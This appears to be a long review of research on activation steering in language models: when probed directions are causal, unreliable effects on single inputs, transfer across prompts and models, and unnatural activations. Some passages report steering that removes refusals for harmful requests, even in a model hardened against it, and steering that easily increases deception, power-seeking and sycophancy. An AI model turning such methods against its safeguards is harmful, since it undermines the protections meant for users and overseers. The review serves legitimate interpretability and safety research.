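Steering a model towards a word is easier than steering it towards a correct answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 66.7 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common kind.

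Liu tried 29 configurations of steering, with different layers, strengths and ways of finding the direction, mostly on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy. The main targeted method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering did affect the model, changing 38 to 56 per cent of answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail, but it did at least as much harm as good. The correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question was −0.002. The same code could steer refusal, so a programming fault is unlikely to explain these results.

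Liu suggests that the direction for these errors overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly. About 88 per cent of the direction coincided with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The direction may therefore be causal, but in a way that makes it useless for correcting the errors. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so a single fixed vector may be too crude for this task.

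Timing is another possible explanation. The probe read the last token of a finished response. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, accuracy was only 54.4 per cent, where chance was 50. Much of what the probe detects therefore emerges while the model writes the answer, and some of it may be a result of the mistake rather than its cause. Such a signal can still help decide which answers to withhold. When Liu used a probe for correctness to keep the 60 per cent of answers with the highest scores, 72.3 per cent of those kept were right, 5.5 percentage points more than without selection.

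Some directions may fail to control a behaviour because they detect it only weakly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes ablating, in each of three models, a direction associated with giving up an answer. Removing the directions with detection scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect. Removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest direction detected the behaviour significantly better than chance, so statistical significance did not reliably indicate causal influence. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and the perfect detectors for invented entities show that high accuracy isn't enough to make a direction causal.

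### Steering without a readable answer

A direction can also steer a behaviour without predicting it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts with worked examples, such as words and their opposites, and on prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if the model's accuracy exceeded 10 per cent, and an answer counted as readable if the logit lens placed it among the top ten tokens more than 10 per cent of the time.

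| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable with the logit lens | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable with the logit lens | 10 | 1 |

In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added at layer 4 made the model name the capitals of countries with up to 88 per cent accuracy. In unsteered runs, the lens found the right capital among the top ten tokens for at most 5.6 per cent of countries at any layer. A researcher who used the lens to decide whether to try steering would have missed this vector. Nadaf's explanation is that the vector works like an instruction to carry out the task, and the later layers then compute the answer.

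A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases that the lens missed, but not in the other five. Nadaf also trained a second probe on shuffled labels to guard against probes that merely learn which answers are common. This control mattered for the colours of objects, where a probe could include the right colour among its ten guesses more than 80 per cent of the time without using the object.

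In these cases, "readable" refers to the answer, such as Paris, while the vector represents the task of naming a capital, so they are not the exact reverse of the invented entities case. The same vector might be excellent at detecting whether a prompt contains examples of that task. Nadaf's results therefore show that a vector can cause a behaviour when the final answer cannot yet be read from the activations, but not that the vector is unrelated to everything a probe could detect.

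### How often predictive directions turn out to be causal

Nobody has tested a representative sample of directions, so there is no reliable overall success rate. In Nadaf's study, steering worked in 58 of the 61 combinations with a readable answer, but it counted as working if it reached just 10 per cent accuracy at the best layer and strength. In the largest Pythia model Billa tested, steering worked for 9 of 23 concepts. On AxBench, where a high score also required fluent and relevant text, the difference in means detected most concepts well but scored only an eighth of the maximum for steering. A good detector is therefore worth trying as a steering direction, but its accuracy is a poor guide to how large or useful the effect will be.

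Steering seems to work best when the model can already produce the behaviour and the steering vector can affect the relevant outputs. Nadaf found that the tasks a model could partly do without help were also the easiest to steer, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Shafran and Geva's results on responsiveness are consistent with this. A model readily refuses or leaves out a code fence in other circumstances. Correcting a medical answer requires different reasoning for each question, so it is less surprising that one fixed vector did not help.

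Whether a direction controls behaviour also depends on the detector's labels. A direction that separates kinds of prompt won't necessarily control the reply, and one read after the answer may reflect an outcome the model has already reached. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing among candidate directions based on their effects, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. But Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal in a model with 72 billion parameters, and Billa cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues that found directions with causal effects for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear how steering changes with model size. The number of steerable concepts in Billa's Pythia models rose from 5 to 9 as the models grew from 160 million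 to 6.9 billion parameters, but most of that range is tiny by current standards. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) cites a comparison in which steering with contrasting prompts became less effective as models grew. Galeone and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 9B resisted the steering that had worked in the 2B version, even though the angle between the detection and control directions was almost the same.

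## Whether steering works across inputs, prompts and models

A direction can control a behaviour on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Most steering experiments report one number for a whole set of prompts, such as a refusal rate or a mean slope. That number can be the same whether steering has a similar effect on every prompt or works on some and has the opposite effect on others.

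Steerability is another name for the interventional slope, measured here on a single input. An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely.

Suppose the behaviour score is the log-odds that the model picks the answer showing the behaviour, and ten inputs have these slopes:

2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, −0.4, −0.9, −1.5

Three of these ten inputs are anti-steerable, yet the average slope is 0.6, the same as for a vector with a slope of 0.6 on every input. If the input with a slope of −0.9 starts with log-odds of 0.5, steering at α = 1 lowers the log-odds to −0.4, and the model switches away from the answer the researcher wanted. If the log-odds start at 5, they fall to 4.1 and the answer stays the same.

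The average slope also depends on the mix of inputs. If 70% of users' questions resemble the last three, the average is about −0.3, even though the model responds to each kind of question as before. Lucas's consumption slope changed for a similar reason when a new policy altered the mix of permanent and transitory income.

### Opposite effects within one dataset

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic test of steering on single inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly written by a language model, about personality, political and religious views, and risky tendencies such as seeking power. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour that dataset tests for. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector at the answer token. They steered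 Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on new questions, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Random sampling of the replies cannot explain this, because Tan and colleagues read the logits directly. The slopes tended to cluster around the median when it was high, but when it was low, as in a dataset about preferring immediate rewards, they more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. The choice of layer does not seem to be the cause either. When they searched again for the best layer on the worst datasets, it was the same for almost all of them.

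Part of the variation came from the form of the answer. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the score for a behaviour by 0.5 and raises "Yes" relative to "No" by 1. The slope is then 1.5 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −0.5 where "No" does. With equal numbers of each, the average slope is 0.5 even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind towards "Yes" or "No" and towards the letters A or B. "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards, but the favoured letter differed between datasets. The biases appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the data used to build the vectors. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not help, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer, not in the model's preference before steering. These biases explained a large part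 of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

### Changed system and user prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector built under one prompt works under another. To encourage or discourage the behaviour, they added an instruction such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In some tests the user's message contradicted the system prompt they had used when building the vector.

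Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt tended to be easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama 2 and 0.694 for Qwen. But rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every slope fell by half. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. A developer could therefore use the original slopes to guess which behaviours will respond under a new prompt, but would need new measurements to know how strongly.

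Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and how well the vectors transferred. It is still a problem, because developers often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

### Predicting which behaviours will steer

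Braun tried to explain the failures using 36 of these behaviour datasets and Llama 2 7B, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions. Steering lowered the score it was meant to raise on about a third of all test inputs, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. This count includes every fall, however small, so it overstates how often the model's answer changed.

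Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering would work, and researchers can measure both before they steer anything.

The first is how closely the differences between paired examples agree. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two differences are (4, 3) and (4, −3). Each has length 5, and their average is (4, 0), so each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the average. If they are (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) instead, their lengths are the same, but the average is only (1.4, 0) because most of what distinguishes each pair cancels out, and the cosine similarity falls to 0.28. The typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in Braun's most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

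The second predictor is the separation between the two groups of activations along the steering direction. To measure it, Braun projected the activations onto that direction and divided the gap between the groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. In the earlier example of four toy replies, the averages are 4.8 and −0.2 and the standard deviation in each group is 1.6, so the separation is 5/1.6, or about 3.1. Datasets with high separation were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the least steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped heavily.

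Braun takes both findings as evidence that some behaviours have non-linear representations. If one question needs a shift along the first axis and another along the second, no single vector can provide both. The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so the problem seems to be the direction of the shift, not its size.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. Vectors for the same behaviour could be nearly perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, but no method was clearly best, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all seven. However, the inputs that responded well within a dataset often differed between methods. Failure on a given input therefore depends partly on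 the vector, so better vectors could prevent some failures.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, confirmed the predictors on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets, but offered a different explanation. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.69 to 0.82, so it accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the variation.

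A further test used artificial activations in which the concept had one true direction and other features were active at random. The closer the difference in means was to the true direction, the higher the signal-to-noise ratio tended to be (rank correlation 0.91). A perfectly linear concept can therefore separate poorly if the researcher estimates its direction badly.

Random noise is probably not the main reason for poor recovery. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so adding examples changed its direction little. A more likely cause is a factor that regularly accompanies the behaviour in the training data, since averaging would not remove it. Neither study establishes whether the cause is such a factor or a non-linear representation.

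*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict both studies. Across 50 behaviours, it found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045). But Bas and Novak used the raw gap between the groups without dividing it by the spread within each. A gap of 5 is large if the spread is 1.6 and small if it is 20. They also had a model rate free-form replies, while Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, measured choices between two answers, so the predictors may not carry over to ordinary writing.

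### Replication across model families

Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues built separate steering vectors for Llama 2 and Qwen, and the behaviours' steerability in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the changed ones.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found much less regular results in *Steering off Course*, which repeated three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, replace the worked examples in a prompt. Function vectors are built from the average output of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Task vectors overwrite an activation with one taken from a prompt that contains the examples. The researchers tested both on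 11 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it, and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples.

| Share of the five-example accuracy recovered | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
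| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Each cell gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached that level. The default settings came from work on a few models and often failed elsewhere. The figures for the best settings are optimistic because the researchers picked the settings that gave the best results for each combination.

The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. It adds no vector. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score of the original Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, left that of Llama 3 8B unchanged at 0.49 and lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

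Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and found no clear pattern. Their results show that successful steering in a few models is weak evidence that it will work in others, even for tasks that the models can already do. The results do not directly concern differences in means for behaviours such as refusal, which Arditi and colleagues controlled in 13 models.

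### Kinds of behaviour, and the comparison with prompting

A developer can often get the same behaviour by prompting the model for it. Bas and Novak compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that simply told it what to be. For each of 50 behaviours, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies showed the behaviour.

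| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering gave mixed results on a fifth type, style. It could produce double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

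Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply knowledge. A vector might make a reply sound more anxious, but imitating Marie Curie requires particular facts about her, which one fixed shift does not retrieve. This fits the earlier finding that steering works best when the model can already produce the behaviour. Steering could also be misused, since inventing facts, seeking power and flattering the user were among the easiest behaviours to increase.

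Steering's small advantages over prompting in the first two rows are less impressive because its replies were less relevant and coherent. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, while coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A reply can score highly for extraversion without answering the question. Bas and Novak also used the same layer for every behaviour, which may have made steering less effective for some of them. On AxBench, which does count relevance and fluency, prompting scored far higher than steering with the difference in means.

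### Fitting the intervention to the input

These results could be evidence against a crude method rather than against steering in general. If different inputs need different shifts, a better method could choose the shift for each input. Shafran and Geva's finding that the best direction changes with the context supports this argument.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single difference in means with several. For each steered attention head, it sorts the activations with the behaviour into two to six clusters, and does the same for those without it. It then pairs clusters across the two sets so that the directions from one to the other are as similar as possible. While the model runs, the method picks the direction that best fits the current activation. Across six models, it improved the main TruthfulQA score by an average of 9.9 per cent over the best fixed-direction method,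 and by up to 23.5 per cent. That score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always answering "I don't know". The gain supports the idea that one direction is too few, but it is modest, and the average does not show how many answers became worse.

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) varies the steering layer from input to input. It uses 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets, with the same two models and measure of steerability. Steering each input at its own best layer raised average steerability by 55 per cent in Llama 2 and 86 per cent in Qwen. The best layer was typically 3.8 layers away from the usual one in Llama 2 and 6.5 in Qwen.

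But these figures come from trying every layer on an input and keeping the best, which a developer cannot do without knowing which answer is wanted. Choosing this way can produce a large gain even when nothing predicts which layer will be best. If an input's slopes at 32 layers were scattered independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best would be about 2, a gain of 100 per cent. The more relevant test is whether the best layer can be predicted from the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to do this, and it consistently did better than a fixed layer, under both the original and changed prompts. The gains of 55 and 86 per cent are an upper limit on what such a predictor could achieve.

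### Imitating a prompt

The strongest recent results come from Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which treats a prompt as a form of steering. They run a model on the same reply with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then subtract the activations without the instruction from those with it to find what the instruction adds at each token. This difference is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

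Their method learns a direction v and a rule for how much of it to add:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The weights w and the number b, together with the activation h, determine the steering strength at each token. Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble those produced by prompting. The best version does this at every layer.

On AxBench, where the maximum is 2, this version scored 0.871 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting and 0.178 for a difference in means. In the 9B model, the scores were 1.120, 1.075 and 0.322. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, and compared the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Their method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100, against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. A difference in means scored 28.9 to 34.8. Steering can therefore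 match or beat prompting on some tasks, even when the simplest steering method does poorly.

Varying the strength by token accounts for only part of the improvement. A constant vector at every layer, trained the same way to imitate the prompt, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 on the same three models. Training the vectors and using all the layers seem to matter more.

The results were worse for instructions about format, such as writing a set number of sections. In Gemma 2 9B, prompting produced the right format 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for the best steering method. Some of these instructions contain a number that a single vector cannot represent. When those were excluded, the paper's method beat prompting in three of four models. Combining steering with prompting worked better than prompting alone. In Phi-3, for example, it raised accuracy from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent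 and lowered coherence only from 84.6 to 82.2.

These successes are evidence for trained interventions more than for the observed relationship between a direction and a behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte fit the intervention to examples in which a prompt has already produced sycophancy, rather than finding a direction that accompanies sycophancy and assuming that it also causes it. Their method therefore needs a prompt that works, and has no examples to fit where prompting fails.

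It is also hard to tell how far the new methods fix the failures that Tan and colleagues found. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* points out that researchers mostly test new methods on datasets they choose themselves, which makes improvements hard to compare. Researchers have measured slopes on single inputs from the original datasets for only one of these three methods, the choice of layer. A higher average on AxBench or TruthfulQA could come from fewer anti-steerable inputs or from larger gains on inputs that already responded well.

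## Whether steered activations are states the model would reach by itself

Heyman and Vandeputte trained their intervention to reproduce activations that a prompt had already produced. Ordinary steering has no such target, so it may create activations that no ordinary text would produce. If it does, the slope observed in ordinary activations may not predict how the model behaves when steered.

An activation can be unusual even if its projection is not. Many people are 190 cm tall and many weigh 50 kg, but few people are both that tall and that light. Similarly, steering can give an activation the projection of an honest reply while the rest of the activation remains typical of a lie. The first check of whether an intervention is modest, comparing α with the usual spread of the projection, would not detect this.

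### Whether a prompt could produce the same activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At a given layer, these prompts produce only isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions.
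2. Earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues showed that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. The squared distance between their activations is an analytic function of the model's weights, which is a very smooth kind of function. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume, and randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing there.
3. Adding a steering vector keeps the function analytic, even if the vector is a difference in means computed from the same model. A steered activation therefore almost never equals the activation from any prompt.
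4. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the two activations would almost surely differ at the next.

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random draw of the model's initial weights. The proof assumes that the network uses analytic functions internally, that its initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and that training takes a finite number of steps. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

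The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only an exact match between a steered activation and one that a prompt could produce. Suppose prompts could produce only the values 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and steering moved the activation to a random point between 0 and 1. The chance of landing exactly on one of those values is zero, but the nearest is never more than 0.0005 away. The theorem would apply even to a steering vector too small to change a single word of the output. The distance to the nearest activation that a prompt could produce matters more, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

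Their experiments suggest that the gap is not tiny. They steered three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, either away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each. They tried to recover a prompt from the activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search worked for unsteered activations but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, and the model answered it as it would without steering. But the search considered only prompts of the original length and built them one token at a time, so a longer prompt might come closer.

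The researchers also tried longer prompts that began with up to 64 harmful requests and answers. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This suggests that the prompt and the vector work differently, although a long prompt also changes activations in ways unrelated to refusal.

A model can be more vulnerable to steering than to prompts. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with forcing the model to start its reply with "Here". Both methods made the ordinary Llama 3 8B comply with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. In a version trained to resist disturbances to its activations, steering still succeeded 91 per cent of the time, while forcing "Here" never did. The failure of this one attack doesn't rule out that other prompts would work.

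### Steering at the size of the natural change

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the activations from one particular prompt, rather than asking whether any prompt could produce a steered activation. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a query. The correct version paired English words with their Spanish translations, and the shuffled version put the same words in the wrong pairs. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt and tried to make it translate by changing the activation at the last token.

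They tested this task in Llama 3.1 8B and a present-to-past-tense task in Qwen 2.5 7B, using function vectors and 64 new prompts for each model. The score is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, scaled so that 1 is the increase from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
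|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural change is the distance between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts at the chosen layer. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as large in Qwen, with a length of 210.80, and 26 times as large in Llama, with a length of 20.22.

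The second row shows the activation-replacement test, which copied in the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer. This had almost no effect, though it should have worked if steering worked by recreating that state. However, the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt, so the model may represent the task at those tokens or build it up over several layers.

The effect at the natural scale may be weak because the vector is shorter, without any abrupt change in the response to steering. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, a vector 77 times shorter would score 0.544/77, or about 0.007, in Qwen, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, which is within the 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.002 to 0.035. One interventional slope could therefore fit both strengths, but two points are too few to show that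 the relationship is linear.

The relationship in unsteered runs was a much worse guide. In Qwen, replacing the shuffled examples with correct ones moved the activation by 2.74 and produced the full effect. Steering moved it 77 times as far and produced about half the effect. Per unit of distance, the effect was therefore about 140 times as large with correct examples as with steering. In Llama, it was about 30 times as large.

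Shih and colleagues also tried other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none had much of the intended effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task scored 0.665, higher than the right vector, while a random one scored 0.175. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that the vector represents the intended task. These results come from one task and layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

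In another experiment, the researchers changed a value that a model did go on to use. They trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then edited its internal record of one part of the state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state matched the edited record 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits. The answer also changed correctly when they changed the next move, which is stronger evidence about the model's computation than a change in a single answer.

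### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference in means, produce activations outside the natural distribution. They call this divergence and argue that it is harmless for many purposes in two cases. In the first, later layers ignore the change, for example by multiplying the altered number by zero. In the second, later layers are affected only by which side of a boundary the activation is on. If a layer's output depends only on whether a number is positive, raising that number from 1 to an unusual 3 makes no difference.

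Divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, like the dormant one that Makelov and colleagues described. Grant and colleagues give an example of a network that computes three numbers from a four-number activation, replaces any negative ones with zero and adds up the results. A positive total means the input belongs to class A.

1. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their totals are 0.25, entirely from the first unit, and 0.5, entirely from the second.
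2. The natural activations for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Both totals are 0.
3. The third unit adds the first two numbers of the activation and subtracts the other two. The result is zero or negative for all four natural activations, so this unit never contributes.
4. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).
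5. The third unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the other two contribute nothing. The total is positive, so the network answers A.

Steering has the intended effect here, but through a unit that the network never uses to recognise class A. This can cause errors in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that the third unit and a context signal can together produce a third answer, C. The steered input still gives A when the signal is weak, but it gives C when the signal exceeds 0.75. No natural input gives C unless the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only weak signals would therefore think that steering was safe.

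Their proposed remedy, for interventions that are themselves trained, is to penalise the distance between the activation the intervention produces and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On artificial data, training with this penalty instead of the usual objective cut a measure of the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. The intervention still gave the intended answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and it worked better on classes left out of training. In a Llama-based model, adding a small penalty to the usual objective also reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

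Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, so the penalty discourages both. An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. In the four-number network, the average of the two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a total of 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A.

### The usable range of steering strength

Steering usually has little effect at low strengths, works over some range and produces incoherent text beyond it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of this response in a simplified model and compares it with the behaviour of eleven real models. The probability that a reply expressed the intended concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. The probabilities of most individual words related to the concept rose and then fell,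 as probability concentrated on a few words. With steering towards joy at the very high strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

They also measured cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. It was lowest without steering and at first rose with the square of α. The intended effect is roughly proportional to α when α is small, so halving α roughly halves the effect but cuts the rise in cross-entropy to about a quarter. For example, if α = 2 raises a behaviour score by 0.2 and cross-entropy by 0.04, α = 1 raises them by about 0.1 and 0.01. This helps explain why there is a usable range of α.

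At high strengths, cross-entropy stops rising because the prompt no longer affects the output. Models rescale activations to a standard size before computing the next token. In the earlier toy example, rescaling the two accurate replies, (1, 1) and (1, −3), to length one gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.32, −0.95). After steering both with α = 50, the rescaled activations are (0.60, 0.80) and (0.64, 0.77), which are almost identical and close to the steering direction, (0.6, 0.8).

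In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the intended effect of steering separately from the damage it caused in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They paired answers that showed a concept with answers that showed its opposite. They used the relative probability of the two answers to measure the model's preference for the concept, and their combined probability to measure its ability to give a sensible answer. On a log-odds scale, preference changed linearly at low steering strengths, then curved and flattened. The ability to answer was highest near zero steering, then declined and levelled off as steering became stronger.

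Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that the later layers learned to handle. They model preference as

preference = (a·m + b)·D(m) + c

where m is the steering strength and D(m) falls from 1 towards 0 as the activation leaves that region. Suppose a is 1, b and c are 0, and D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/100). Preference is then 0.99 at m = 1 and 5 at m = 10, but only 4 at m = 20, so doubling the strength makes steering less effective. In most of their tests, the full formula explained more than 95 per cent of the variation. However, it has nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues fitted D to the model's behaviour instead of measuring how far the activations had moved from natural ones. The close fit is therefore only weak evidence for their explanation.

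Different models also break down in different ways under strong steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another model to predict. Qwen 2.5 drifted into Chinese, and its perplexity exceeded 2,400. Gemma 3 repeated itself, which kept its perplexity low because repetition is easy to predict. A developer who relied on perplexity alone would miss the repetition.

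The usable range also depends on the steering method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts telling it to be dishonest, then steered it towards honesty. One method added the same vector to every token's activation. Two others changed only activations whose projection was on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moved the projection to a value typical of honest replies, and the other reflected it across the boundary.

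At their best settings, all three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence of about 87 to 89. But small changes in layer or strength made the fixed vector perform much worse. The selective methods worked over a wider range of settings and caused less repetition in long conversations. This advantage may come from keeping the projection closer to natural values, but it could also come from leaving many tokens unchanged.

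Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α by finding the value at which the output clearly degenerates and searching only below it. Usable changes can still be large. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that effective steering vectors often had to be at least about as long as the activation itself. Its remedy is to steer first and then move the result back towards natural activations with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy data into realistic data.

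### Following the curve of natural activations

If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them can pass through unnatural states. For example, if the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, roughly equally far from all seven days. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

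*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Manifold steering replaces the model's activation with points along this curve. The researchers compared this with using points along a straight line, trying 50 points on each path.

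Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the unsteered model's answer probabilities and added up the steered outputs' distances from it along each path.

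| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight line took the outputs 2.8 times as far from natural ones.

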